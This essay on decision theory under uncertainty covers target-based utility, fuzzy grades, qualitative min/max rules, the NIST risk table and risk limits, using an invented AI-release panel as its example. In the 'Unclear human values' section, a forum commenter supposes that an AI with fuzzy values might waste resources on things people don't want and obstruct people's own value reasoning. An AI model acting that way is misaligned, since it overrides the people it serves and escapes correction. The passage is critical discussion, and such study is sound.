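A second reading turns value scores into probabilities. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that expected utility can be the probability of doing at least as well as an uncertain benchmark. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended this to Savage's theory, where the probabilities are the decision-maker's own. Let *X* be the uncertain outcome of an option and *T* the uncertain target. If the utility of each outcome *x* is the chance that the target is no higher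 than *x*, then

*EU* = *p*₁*P*(*T* ≤ *x*₁) + … + *pₙP*(*T* ≤ *xₙ*) = *P*(*T* ≤ *X*)

provided that *T* and *X* are independent.

A hospital choosing a backup battery has a real target of this kind, because the battery must last as long as the power cut. In this invented case, cuts last 2, 4 or 8 hours with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A battery's score is the probability that it lasts through the cut, so a life of 2 hours scores 0.5, 4 hours scores 0.8 and 8 hours scores 1. Battery P always lasts 4 hours and scores 0.8. Battery Q is equally likely to last 2 or 8 hours and scores 0.75, so the hospital should buy P.

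But the figure for Q assumes that its battery life is independent of the length of the cut. Suppose half of all cuts happen in cold weather, when they last 2, 4 or 8 hours with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. In mild weather, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The overall probabilities are the same as before. If Q lasts 2 hours in cold weather and 8 in mild weather, it covers 20% of cold-weather cuts and all mild-weather cuts, which is 60% of all cuts. If it lasts 8 hours in cold weather and 2 in mild weather, it covers 90% of all cuts and is the better battery. The totals differ because the connection between the scores and the probabilities has changed, although the scores and probabilities themselves are the same.

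Bordley and LiCalzi give a similar example with investments. The same nominal return should count for less when inflation is high, so a fixed score for each return is wrong. They suggest setting a separate target for each state of the world, calculating the chance of meeting it in that state, and averaging those chances, weighted by the probabilities of the states, as in the battery calculation. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat expected utility as the special case of benchmarking in which the option and the benchmark are independent.

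The target reading also explains some attitudes to risk. If low targets are the most likely, the first few units of an outcome raise the chance of success the most and each later unit adds less, as in a cautious person's utility function. Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe such a person as a believer in Murphy's Law.

This reading shows how far the release panel's benefit grades are from the scores needed in a calculation that includes incidents. With a loss *L* of 50 units, the worst outcome is an incident after withholding the system, at −49.9, and the best is open release without an incident, at 0.9. Rescaling these two outcomes to 0 and 1 changes the incident-free scores from 0.9 to 1 for open release (A), from 0.6 to about 0.994 for vetted users (B) and from 0.1 to about 0.984 for withholding (C). Once the risk of an incident is included, the chances of meeting the target are about 98.0%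 for A, 99.0% for B and 98.4% for C, so B ranks first, as it did earlier with the same *L*. A panel that called B's 0.6 "a 60% chance of meeting our target" and then subtracted 50 for an incident would be using two different targets.

It is less clear that such a target exists outside cases like the battery. Any utility function with an upper and a lower limit can be converted mathematically into a target, even if the person has never thought of one. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest interpreting the target as the value of walking away from the decision, a ruin threshold that the person doesn't know exactly, or a standard of what it is fair to expect, but they admit that none of these seems completely convincing. Bordley and LiCalzi argue that targets are at least easier to talk about than utilities, since people only have to judge probabilities. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations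 for Multiattribute Utility* shows that some utility functions over several attributes, such as cost and safety, have no equivalent target.

### Does fuzziness reduce to probability?

Because both readings turn grades into probabilities, a sceptic may ask why anyone needs a separate theory of fuzziness. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued in 1982 that people who express uncertainty in numbers should use probabilities, or numbers that convert into them. His argument relies on scoring forecasts once the outcome is known. A common penalty is the squared difference between the stated number and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives both "incident" and "no incident" a possibility of 1 gets a total penalty of 1 whatever happens. This is certain to be worse than giving each 0.5, for which the total penalty is always 0.5.

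A defender of possibility theory can answer that a possibility of 1 means only that nothing known rules the event out, so it is not a forecast. There is also no later event against which to score a grade for how well "hot" describes a cup of coffee at a known temperature. Lindley's argument is therefore strong against anyone who uses possibilities to bet or choose under uncertainty, but has little force against grades for vague words.

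The decision analyst Simon French raised a different problem, that the grades in fuzzy decision analysis have no clear operational meaning. A utility of 0.7 corresponds to a choice that a person would make, but it is hard to say what someone must do for a membership grade to be 0.7 and not 0.6. The likelihood and target readings give the grades an operational meaning, but they also require the grades to obey the rules of probability.

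Kreinovich and Kosheleva try to keep both. They assume that some increasing function *f* converts an expert's degree of confidence into a subjective probability, which the expert's choices between lotteries can reveal. They look for an *f* that turns the expert's way of combining degrees of confidence with "and" into multiplication of probabilities. They acknowledge that no *f* does this exactly for the minimum, but one does for a rule that is practically indistinguishable from it.

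Their procedure has a gap because the expert's "and" does not determine a unique *f*. If *f* turns "and" into multiplication, so does *f* squared. An expert who multiplies grades could therefore use a grade of 0.7 to mean a probability of either 0.7 or 0.49. Only the lotteries can be used to determine which probability the expert means, and they would give that probability without any grade.

Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, attacked the logic itself. He took the standard rules, under which "and" is the minimum, "or" is the maximum and "not" subtracts from 1, and added that logically equivalent statements must have equal grades. Let "the risk is low" have a grade of 0.2 and "the benefit is high" a grade of 0.4. Classical logic treats these two statements as equivalent:

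- It is not true that the risk is low and the benefit is not high. This gets 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8.
- Either the benefit is high, or the risk is not low and the benefit is not high. This gets max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6.

Elkan proved that avoiding such clashes requires any two statements to have either the same grade or grades that add up to 1. The whole system can therefore have at most two different grades.

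Fuzzy logicians reply that they never accepted classical equivalence for vague statements. A review of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* called Elkan's result an "almost obvious fact". Elkan had conceded that classical equivalence was the most controversial of his four conditions, but he thought that the equivalences left without it allowed only restricted reasoning. His theorem shows that a system can't keep all of classical logic and many grades while calculating each compound statement's grade from the grades of its parts. Probability theory keeps the logic and gives up this way of calculating, but the theorem doesn't show that grades are really probabilities.

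Elkan also gave a practical example, in which the evidence that a melon is red inside has a strength of 0.5 and the evidence that it is green outside has a strength of 0.8. The minimum rule gives 0.5 for "watermelon", but Elkan thought the combined strength should be higher because the two signs support each other. If 0.5 and 0.8 were probabilities that already took all the evidence into account, the combined probability couldn't be higher than 0.5 either, since two things together can't be more probable than one of them. Probability does better only because it can use the green skin to raise the probability of red flesh before combining the two. Dubois and Prade accept the general point, and distinguish the logic of vague statements from methods for handling uncertainty, which can't always calculate the figure for a compound statement from the figures for its parts.

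Elkan attributed fuzzy logic's commercial success to the design of the controllers that used it, which typically had fewer than 100 rules, didn't chain conclusions together, and had numbers that engineers or learning algorithms could tune. He searched the technical literature from 1988 on and found no deployed expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk calls the division between controllers and expert systems unfounded, but adds that this doesn't justify using fuzzy logic, and that its supporters still have to explain why it suits vagueness and uncertainty. A controller that works after tuning is weak evidence about what its grades mean, because tuning can make up for a poor interpretation.

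### Unclear human values

The same dispute came up in an online forum discussion that the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong started about an AI that has to act on unclear human values. Armstrong argued that part of this unclarity is fuzziness rather than uncertainty, because it would remain even if we knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. He thought the AI has to draw boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable worlds, and that people can't know where those boundaries are, much as an image classifier draws its own boundary between cats and dogs.

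For a single choice, the two views can lead to the same calculation. Suppose an AI gives equal weight to two accounts of what people value, one based on total welfare and one on average welfare. Policy X scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, policy Y scores 0 and 10, and policy Z scores 6 on both. The weighted scores are 5, 5 and 6, so the AI picks Z whether the weights are probabilities or degrees of fit.

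The difference matters when the AI can ask a question. If one account is correct and a question would reveal which, the AI can expect a score of 10 after asking, so the answer is worth up to 4 points. If the weights are fuzzy, asking has no value because there is nothing to find out.

One commenter argued that an AI with permanently fuzzy values might waste vast resources on things people don't want. It might also obstruct people who were still working out their values, since their conclusions could differ from its own. In the commenter's view, fuzzy values wouldn't make the AI safe unless people could shut it down or correct it, and if they could, most of the safety would come from that ability.

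Armstrong agreed that the fuzziness would never disappear completely. He saw it as protection against pushing a slightly wrong measure of human values to an extreme, and he would accept a known loss to avoid a likely disaster. He considered the loss tolerable because he thought extra resources add less and less to what people value. He later said he wasn't sure "uncertainty" or even "fuzziness" was the best description.

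His test for telling them apart is also questionable. A Bayesian can treat what people mean by "acceptable" as an unknown that remains uncertain even after every physical fact is known. The AI would then have probabilities that no observation could change, and asking would be useless on either view.

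## When is taking the minimum or maximum a rational rule?

A panel may be able to rank outcomes from worst to best, and states of the world from impossible to fully possible, without being able to put meaningful numbers on either. It then can't calculate a meaningful average, but it can use the rules of *qualitative decision theory*, which are built from minimums and maximums. *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory* (Dubois and Prade, 1995) sets out an early version whose only operations are comparing levels and reversing their order.

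Taking the minimum passes the relabelling test on a shared scale, but this shows only that the calculation is stable. Showing that the rule is a reasonable way to choose requires finding conditions on a person's choices that lead to it, as von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage did for expected utility.

### Two rules on a five-level scale

Suppose the panel grades both possibility and value from 0 to 4. A possibility of 0 means the panel rules a state out, and 4 means nothing it knows counts against the state. A value of 0 is the worst outcome and 4 is the best. To reverse a possibility, the panel subtracts it from 4. The levels in this table are invented.

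| State of the world | Possibility | Reversed possibility | Value of open release | Value of vetted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempts serious misuse | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Amateurs attempt it | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A well-funded group attempts it | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If *π*(*s*) is the possibility of state *s*, *n* reverses a level, and *v*(*s*) is the value of the option's outcome in that state, then

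*pessimistic utility* = the minimum over all states of max(*n*(*π*(*s*)), *v*(*s*))

For open release, the larger numbers in the three states are 4, 1 and 3, so its pessimistic utility is 1. For vetted release, they are 3, 2 and 3, so its pessimistic utility is 2. The panel should therefore prefer vetted release.

The reversed possibility limits how far an implausible disaster can lower an option's score. Open release has a value of 0 if a well-funded group attempts misuse, but the possibility of that state is only 1, so it can't lower the score below 3. An older rule by the statistician Abraham Wald judges each option by its worst outcome, however implausible, and would score open release 0 and the other option 1.

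The optimistic rule looks for a good outcome that is also plausible:

*optimistic utility* = the maximum over all states of min(*π*(*s*), *v*(*s*))

The smaller numbers are 4, 1 and 0 for open release and 3, 2 and 1 for vetted release. The scores are therefore 4 and 3, and an optimistic panel prefers open release.

*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, 1998) treats both rules as special cases of a rule that takes a median. In the paper's example, a driver picks a route to a meeting and will be slightly late if the road is clear and very late if there is a traffic jam. If these outcomes have values of 3 and 1, the route's score is the median of 3, 1 and the driver's confidence that the road is clear. A confidence of 4 gives a score of 3, as if the driver were certain to be only slightly late. A confidence of 2 gives a score of 2, and a confidence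 of 0 gives a score of 1.

Suppose a clear road and a jam are both fully possible. An optimist's confidence in a clear road is 4 because nothing rules it out, while a pessimist's is 0 because nothing rules out a jam.

### What the rules ask people to accept

Dubois and colleagues begin, like Savage, with a person's ranking of options. Anyone whose ranking meets these five conditions chooses as if they were using the pessimistic rule:

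- The ranking is complete and transitive.
- The person isn't indifferent between all outcomes.
- Replacing an outcome with one at least as good never makes an option worse.
- If F beats both G and some certain outcome, F still beats G after someone raises all of G's worse results to the level of that outcome.
- If G and H each beat F, then so does an option that gives the worse of G's and H's results in every state.

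The optimistic rule reverses the direction of the last two conditions. For example, if F beats both G and H, it must also beat an option that gives the better of G's and H's results in every state. *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* presents such conditions as a way to test the theory against people's choices.

Expected utility also meets the first three conditions, but the fifth is hard to accept when the odds are known. Suppose one bet pays £100 if a coin lands heads and another pays £100 if it lands tails. An option that gives the worse of the two results in every state pays nothing, so under the fifth condition a person who preferred each bet to a certain £1 would have to prefer nothing to £1. A pessimist who treats heads and tails as fully possible avoids this by taking the certain £1. An optimist prefers either bet to a certain £99, because the better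 of the two results is always £100.

Dubois and colleagues designed the theory for one-off decisions, and argue that averaging treats a decision as if it were repeated. This defence is weak for the coin, since someone who bets once still knows that the chance is even. It is more convincing when the panel has no information beyond a ranking of what is more or less possible.

Giang and Shenoy (2001) raise another objection in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*. If a lottery's best and worst prizes are both fully possible, the pessimistic rule rates the lottery no higher than getting the worst prize for certain, and the optimistic rule rates it as high as getting the best prize for certain. They find both ratings unreasonable. They also ask what someone should do if they aren't sure whether they are an optimist or a pessimist.

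Giang and Shenoy's own rule matches each option with an equivalent gamble between the best prize and the worst prize. It then gives the option a pair of numbers, which are the possibility of the best prize and the possibility of the worst prize in that gamble. The best prize for certain gets (1, 0), and the worst for certain gets (0, 1). A lottery in which both are fully possible gets (1, 1), which ranks between them. The rule removes the anomaly while still using only minimums and maximums.

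### Matching possibility with value

The pessimistic formula compares a reversed possibility with a value, such as 3 with 0, so the two scales must be commensurable. In the version of the theory that Giang and Shenoy review, a function *h* converts each level of uncertainty into a level of value. It keeps the levels in order and matches the lowest level with the lowest and the highest with the highest.

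The panel can check the match with a variant of the standard gamble. An analyst describes a gamble in which the best outcome is fully possible and the worst is possible to level *k*. On the five-level scale, the gamble's pessimistic utility is 4 − *k*. If the panel judges this gamble exactly as good as an outcome with a value of 3 when *k* is 1, its answer agrees with the table. If it judges them equally good when *k* is 2, the levels don't match and the panel has to relabel one of the scales.

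Savage's approach makes the likelihood and value scales comparable by ranking guaranteed outcomes and bets on events together. Dubois and colleagues still call this commensurability a "strong assumption", and note that classical utility theory makes it too.

Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, show how much depends on the commensurability assumption. Their example has four outcomes and two states, whose possibilities are 1 and 0.5. Option F gives the best outcome in the first state and the worst in the second, while option G gives the second-best and third-best, respectively. The last two columns show each option's pessimistic utility under two sets of values for the outcomes.

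| Option | First state | Second state | Values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Best | Worst | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| G | Second-best | Third-best | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both sets of values rank the outcomes in the same order, but the preferred option changes. The second state has a reversed possibility of 0.5. All the values in the first set are below 0.5, so the second state has no influence and F is preferred. All the values in the second set are above 0.5, so F's worst outcome counts in full and G is preferred. The panel therefore has to say how possibility levels compare with value levels, as well as how each scale is ordered.

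Couceiro, Dubois and colleagues (2012) point out in *Decision-making with Sugeno integrals* that such rules also need a common scale when they combine several criteria, such as acceptability and benefit.

### Choosing without a common scale

Fargier and Perny then asked which rules remain if nobody matches the scales. They required the preference between two options to depend only on which does better in each state, not on how much better it does or on any third option. Given a few milder conditions, such as ranking outcomes the same way in every state, only one kind of rule remains, in which the panel prefers F to G if the set of states where F is at least as good is more plausible than the set where G is at least as good.

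In the five-level example, open release does better if nobody attempts misuse, and vetted release does better in the other two states. The first state has a possibility of 4, and the other two together have a possibility of 3, the larger of their levels. Vetted release won under the pessimistic rule, but open release wins under this one. This rule ignores how much better one option does than the other, which alone makes it a poor rule for most safety decisions. Open release would still win if misuse by amateurs killed a million people under open release and nobody under vetted release.

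The rule can also rank options in a cycle. Let three states each have a probability of 1/3, and let *x* be the best of three outcomes, *y* the middle one and *z* the worst.

| Option | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| G | *y* | *z* | *x* |
| H | *z* | *x* | *y* |

F does better than G in two of the three states, G does better than H in two, and H does better than F in two. Majority votes can produce the same kind of cycle.

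Fargier and Perny proved that avoiding such cycles limits which preferences the panel can have. If strict preferences are transitive and there are at least three distinct levels of outcome, one group of states must outweigh all the others. The panel prefers an option that does better in every state in this group. If one option does better in some of these states and the other does better in the rest, the panel can't prefer either. When the panel knows nothing about which state is more likely, the group contains every state, so any trade-off between states leaves the panel undecided.

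If the panel insists on a complete and fully transitive ranking, one state has to be more plausible than all the others combined. The panel must then choose the option that does best in that state, using the next most plausible state only to break ties. In the original release example, by far the most plausible state is that none of the options would lead to a serious incident. Open release has the largest benefit in that state, so the panel would have to choose it no matter how terrible an incident would be.

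Dubois, Fargier and Perny (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, also find only one possible form for the rule. They add that if strict preference is transitive, the plausibility orderings that fit it are those used for reasoning from what is normally true, and share a main property of possibility theory. The rule therefore suits statements like "birds normally fly", but this doesn't make it any better at weighing rare disasters. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin had said that an earlier attempt to do without commensurability led to methods that were "either indecisive or very risky".

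A smaller change is to still require the panel to match its value and uncertainty scales, but less completely. Zapico (2001), in *Weakening Commensurability Hypothesis in Possibilistic Qualitative Decision Theory*, explains that the usual assumption requires every level of value to have a matching level of uncertainty. A panel with five levels of value and only three of possibility can't satisfy this. Zapico drops the requirement and describes the rankings that result. They may violate the usual continuity axiom, which requires every outcome to be exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, but they meet a weaker version of it.

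### Ties between unequal options

Even with a common scale, both rules can fail to reward an obvious improvement. Suppose better security changes the values of vetted release from 3, 2 and 1 to 4, 2 and 4, making it better in two states and no worse in the third. The larger numbers used by the pessimistic rule become 4, 2 and 4. The lowest is still 2, so the panel would be indifferent to the improvement even if it cost nothing.

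The optimistic rule is just as insensitive. It gives open release the top score of 4 because the best outcome is fully possible, and it would give the same score to an option that brought the best outcome in every state. If one option does at least as well as another in every state, neither rule ranks it lower, so their only mistake in such cases is to tie the two when one is better.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the cause with a lottery whose prize changes from a trip to the seaside to a trip to the mountains, which the player likes less. Under their rules, the new lottery is either exactly as good as the old one, because winning isn't plausible enough to matter, or exactly as good as the mountain trip itself, because winning is plausible enough to take for granted. If the probability of winning is between 0 and 1, expected utility ranks the new lottery below both the old lottery and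 the mountain trip.

Ties are also common because there are so few scores. If a panel rates thirty options on a five-level scale, at least six must share a score. Weng, in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, examines why these rules are so coarse and proposes a finer version of those that use pairs.

*Leximin* can break such ties by comparing the lowest scores first, then the next lowest, and so on. Under the pessimistic rule, the original vetted release has scores of 2, 3 and 3, in increasing order, and the improved version has 2, 4 and 4. The lowest scores are equal, so leximin compares the second-lowest and ranks the improved version higher.

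Adding up losses can produce the same ranking as leximin if the losses for different scores are far enough apart. Suppose a score of 4 counts as a loss of 1, a score of 3 as a loss of 10, and so on up to 10,000 for a score of 0. The original version then has a total loss of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, and the improved one has 100 + 1 + 1 = 102. With fewer than ten states, ranking by total loss always gives the leximin order. Dividing each total by the number of states gives the expected loss when all states are equally likely.

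This simple repair still misses some improvements. If security raised the value of vetted release only in the third state, from 1 to 2, both values would be below the reversed possibility of 3, so the maximum would be 3 either way and the panel would not see the improvement. A full repair also has to compare the numbers that the maximum discards.

Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, showed that rules of this kind can be repaired to rank a better option strictly higher, and that doing so leads to special kinds of expected utility. Although these have numerical values, a person can apply them using only minimums, maximums and reversed levels, in procedures that generalise leximin and its optimistic counterpart, leximax. *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, by Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, later extended the approach to sequences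 of decisions, again with a basis in expected utility.

A pessimistic panel that wants to avoid wasteful ties can end up maximising expected utility, but with very unequal steps between its levels. In the example with sums, a drop from 1 to 0 in one state subtracts 9,000 units, while a drop from 4 to 3 subtracts 9. A panel might accept those figures if level 0 means mass death, but they are much harder to defend if the bottom two levels are a delayed product and a slightly longer delay.

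### The minimum of two probabilities

The minimum also has a defence within probability theory, but it concerns two probabilities, not a probability and a value score. Suppose two events have probabilities *p* and *q*, and nobody knows how they depend on each other. The probability *t* that both happen then lies in the range

max(*p* + *q* − 1, 0) ≤ *t* ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

Two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens, so the upper limit is the smaller of *p* and *q*. The lower limit is above zero only when *p* and *q* add up to more than 1, because then the events have to overlap.

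In the release example, suppose a serious incident under vetted access requires two things within the year: a user leaks the system (probability 0.02), and a hostile group is ready to do serious harm with it (probability 0.2). If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.004, which is the analysts' figure for option B. But a hostile group might bribe a user to leak the system, so the two may not be independent. Without knowing how they are related, the analysts can say only that the probability of both is between 0 and 0.02.

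The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for choosing when only a range is known. The decision-maker picks a number *α* from 0 to 1 and scores each option as *α* times its best case plus (1 − *α*) times its worst case. Only the best case counts when *α* = 1, and the rule becomes the worst-case rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler when *α* = 0.

If a serious incident is as bad as losing 50 units of benefit, B's expected utility is 0.6 in the best case and 0.6 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.4 in the worst, so its Hurwicz score is *α* − 0.4. Withholding the system scores 0.075 on the original estimates, so the panel should release to vetted users if its *α* is above 0.475 and withhold if it is below. The rule doesn't specify which *α* to use.

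Ulloa, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *How to Deal with High-Impact Low-Probability Events*, use these ideas to defend the minimum. For a rare event the lower limit is usually 0, so if the damage is *D*, the expected loss lies between 0 and min(*p*, *q*) × *D*. Hurwicz's rule then gives a loss of

(1 − *α*) × min(*p*, *q*) × *D*

With the same *α* and the same *D* for every event, the estimated risk is proportional to min(*p*, *q*).

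Their main example is earthquakes. Builders in California design for strong earthquakes, which are fairly frequent there, so these do little damage. In El Paso, Texas, strong earthquakes are very rare, and many buildings could not withstand one. Most of the data on damage comes from places like California, so multiplying the chance of an earthquake in El Paso by the usual damage rate greatly underestimates the risk.

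The example is realistic but doesn't support the minimum. Ulloa and colleagues define *q* as the probability that a randomly chosen building suffers damage *in this event*. Multiplying *p* by that probability gives the exact probability of both, whether or not the two are related. The error in El Paso comes from using another region's *q*.

The minimum doesn't reliably correct this error either. Suppose an earthquake would damage 60% of buildings in El Paso but only 5% in California. If El Paso has a 1% chance of an earthquake, the correct joint probability is 0.6%. Multiplying by California's rate gives 0.05%, while taking the minimum gives 1%, which is closer and errs on the safe side. If the chance is 10%, the correct figure is 6% but the minimum is 5%, which is too low. An engineer would do better to estimate the damage rate for El Paso's own buildings.

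### The table attributed to NIST

Ulloa and colleagues offer the minimum as an explanation for a table they credit to the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In their version, the rows give the probability of the event and the columns give the probability of damage. A dagger marks each entry higher than the minimum of its row and column.

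| Event | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Low† | Low† | Low† | Low† | Low† |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate† |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High† |
| High | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high† |
| Very high | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |

Seventeen of the 25 entries equal the minimum, and the other eight are one level above it. The argument from joint probabilities doesn't explain those eight, because a joint probability can't exceed the minimum, whatever *α* is. Ulloa and colleagues suggest that NIST raised the top row because people tend to ignore very unlikely events, and the last column because people underestimate high probabilities.

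These explanations fit the table poorly. When the probability of damage is very low, the table gives a "low" risk for a very unlikely event but a "very low" risk for a more likely one. Risk therefore falls as the event becomes more likely, which looks more like an error in the printed table than deliberate advice. If people underestimate high probabilities, they should do so for the event as well as for the damage. Yet a high probability of the event with a very high probability of damage gives "very high", while swapping the two gives only "high".

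The NIST 800-30 guide assesses risk in two steps, and the limits on joint probabilities apply only to the first. *Fixing NIST 800-30*, from the FAIR Institute, an industry body for risk analysis, explains that the guide combines the likelihood of an attack with the likelihood that it causes harm to get an "overall likelihood". The guide rates impact, meaning how bad the harm would be, separately. A diagram from the guide, reproduced by ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, shows risk as a combination of overall likelihood and impact. The limits don't apply to this second step because impact is not a probability. Anyone who takes the minimum of a likelihood and an impact needs to match the two scales, as the pessimistic rule also requires.

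Ulloa and colleagues call the minimum "empirically successful" and write that NIST researchers derived the table from a statistical analysis of many rare, damaging events. They cite only the guide, and name no data set or number of events. The guide prescribes no particular method and warns that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement". The table may still have a statistical basis, but it isn't good evidence that the minimum predicts losses. A proper test would compare estimates of *p* and *q* made before a large number of events with the damage that followed.

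## Should a risk be traded against benefits or kept under a limit?

Under a risk limit, decision-makers don't have to match a risk scale with a value scale, because they compare an option's risk only with a stated level of risk.

Suppose the release panel sets a limit of 0.005 on the yearly probability of a serious incident and picks the most beneficial option below it. Open release (A) has a risk of 0.02, so the panel rules it out. Vetted users (B) and withholding (C) are both under the limit, at 0.004 and 0.0005, and the panel chooses B because its benefit is larger. The panel doesn't have to assign a number to how bad an incident would be. It also uses only the order of the benefit grades, so relabelling them in the same order can't change the result.

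### The case for a limit

Many people think that no benefit can justify certain harms. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives several examples from ethics and law. In 1824 the legal writer Thomas Starkie claimed that it is always wrong to convict an innocent person deliberately, however many guilty people one could convict in the process. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that nobody should infringe a person's rights for the sake of general benefits to society. Someone with such a view will object to being asked how much benefit would make up for the harm, and a limit lets them decide without answering that question.

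A developer that already wants to sell a product may be tempted to settle on a low figure for the loss. It has less room to do this if it chose a limit before it knew the results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of risk management, in which organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk while planning and only later identify and analyse the risks.

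A limit can rule out every option, though. A limit of 0.0004 would exclude all three, including withholding the system, and the panel would need another rule to choose among them.

### Hidden prices

By expected value, choosing B means treating an incident as being as bad as losing between 18.75 and about 143 units of benefit. A panel that uses the limit may make this judgment without noticing, and might reject it if someone pointed it out.

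But a limit can select an option that would not have the highest expected value for any size of loss. Suppose the release to vetted users has a benefit of 0.2 instead of 0.6, with the same risk of 0.004. The limit still selects it, because 0.2 is more than the 0.1 for withholding. This table gives the expected values for three sizes of loss.

| Loss *L* | A: 0.9 − 0.02*L* | B: 0.2 − 0.004*L* | C: 0.1 − 0.0005*L* | Best |
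|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.095 | A |
| 35 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.083 | A |
| 50 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.075 | C |

B beats A only if *L* is above 43.75, and it beats C only if *L* is below about 28.6. No loss satisfies both conditions, so B is never the best option. A is best up to a loss of about 41, and C is best above that. B would need a benefit of more than about 0.24 to be the best option for some value of *L*.

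A limit causes a similar problem by excluding options just above it. If B's benefit is again 0.6 and a new option has a risk of 0.0051 and a benefit of 0.9, the limit excludes the new option, so the panel gives up 0.3 units of benefit to avoid 0.0011 of risk. In expected-value terms, that makes sense only if an incident does more than about 273 units of harm. Yet the panel also accepts a larger risk by choosing B over C, which makes sense only if an incident does no more than 143 units of harm.

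Someone who believes in limits can reply that they never meant to decide how much benefit would justify a given risk. They think that a risk above 0.005 wrongs the people exposed to it, while the panel may take a risk below 0.005 for any real benefit. This view is consistent, but it makes decisions depend heavily on the exact figure. Analysts can rarely tell a probability of 0.0049 from one of 0.0051, and a team whose project is just over the limit has a strong reason to lower its estimate.

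### Absolute priority for avoiding catastrophe

A stricter rule compares options first by their probability of catastrophe and uses benefits only to break ties. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a version of this in 2021 to make the precautionary principle precise. That principle, which appears in environmental law, is roughly that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible damage.

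Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out how their rule works. Each outcome gets two utilities. The first is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it is not, and the second covers ordinary costs and benefits. Averaging each by probability gives an option two expected utilities, *EU*₁ and *EU*₂, and *EU*₁ is simply minus the probability of catastrophe. The rule prefers option Y to option X if

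*EU*₁(Y) > *EU*₁(X), or *EU*₁(Y) = *EU*₁(X) and *EU*₂(Y) > *EU*₂(X)

This is called *lexical priority*, because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The rule meets all the usual axioms of expected utility except continuity, which would require accepting some small chance of catastrophe for a large enough benefit.

Lexical utilities work better than giving a catastrophe an infinite loss. Smith imagines a doctor with three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but can also kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so all three medicines get the same score, while the lexical rule correctly picks the third.

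But this rule has a serious problem too, because any difference in the chance of catastrophe outweighs everything else. If the panel counts a serious incident as a catastrophe, the rule requires withholding, and would still require it if B's risk were 0.000501 instead of 0.004 and its benefit were a cure for cancer. Since two options rarely have exactly the same risk, ordinary benefits would almost never affect the decision.

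Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule on practical grounds, since people sometimes have to act when the probabilities and utilities are too uncertain for an ordinary calculation. Daniel Steel and Bartha (2023) add that the lexical model may be a good enough approximation and may lead to better results in practice than a model that needs precise probabilities. Stefánsson accepts that this may be true but doubts that the rule describes what is actually valuable. His main objection concerns the line between a catastrophe and a merely bad outcome.

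In his example, a government is deciding whether to lock down the economy during an epidemic. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown, at most *x* − 1 more patients would need intensive care, and the government decides that the economic gain is worth it. Then a maverick whom everyone distrusts predicts *x* patients, one more than the experts' maximum and just enough to count as catastrophic. There is some chance that he is right, so under the lexical rule no economic gain, however large, can now justify avoiding the lockdown.

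The government could say that the line is vague, and that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. It might then accept one more patient for a small economic gain, and repeat this until the number is clearly catastrophic. Under the rule, it would then prefer to go back to the start, so its preferences form a cycle. Stefánsson argues that the remaining way out leads to paralysis, in which the rule forbids every option. He allows that some catastrophes, such as human extinction, may have a natural boundary, so the objection is weaker for extinction than for "a serious incident", which can be more or less serious.

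### Risks too small to count

Most people who put life before minor comforts still take small risks with life. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) gives the example of someone who drives to a pharmacy because a friend has a headache. The driver may believe that no number of headaches is as bad as one innocent death, yet the trip carries a tiny chance of killing somebody.

Risk managers call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. The simplest way to add this idea to decision theory is to choose a small probability *t*, drop every outcome less likely than *t*, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and calculate expected utility as usual. If the chance of a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy is below *t*, it no longer affects the decision.

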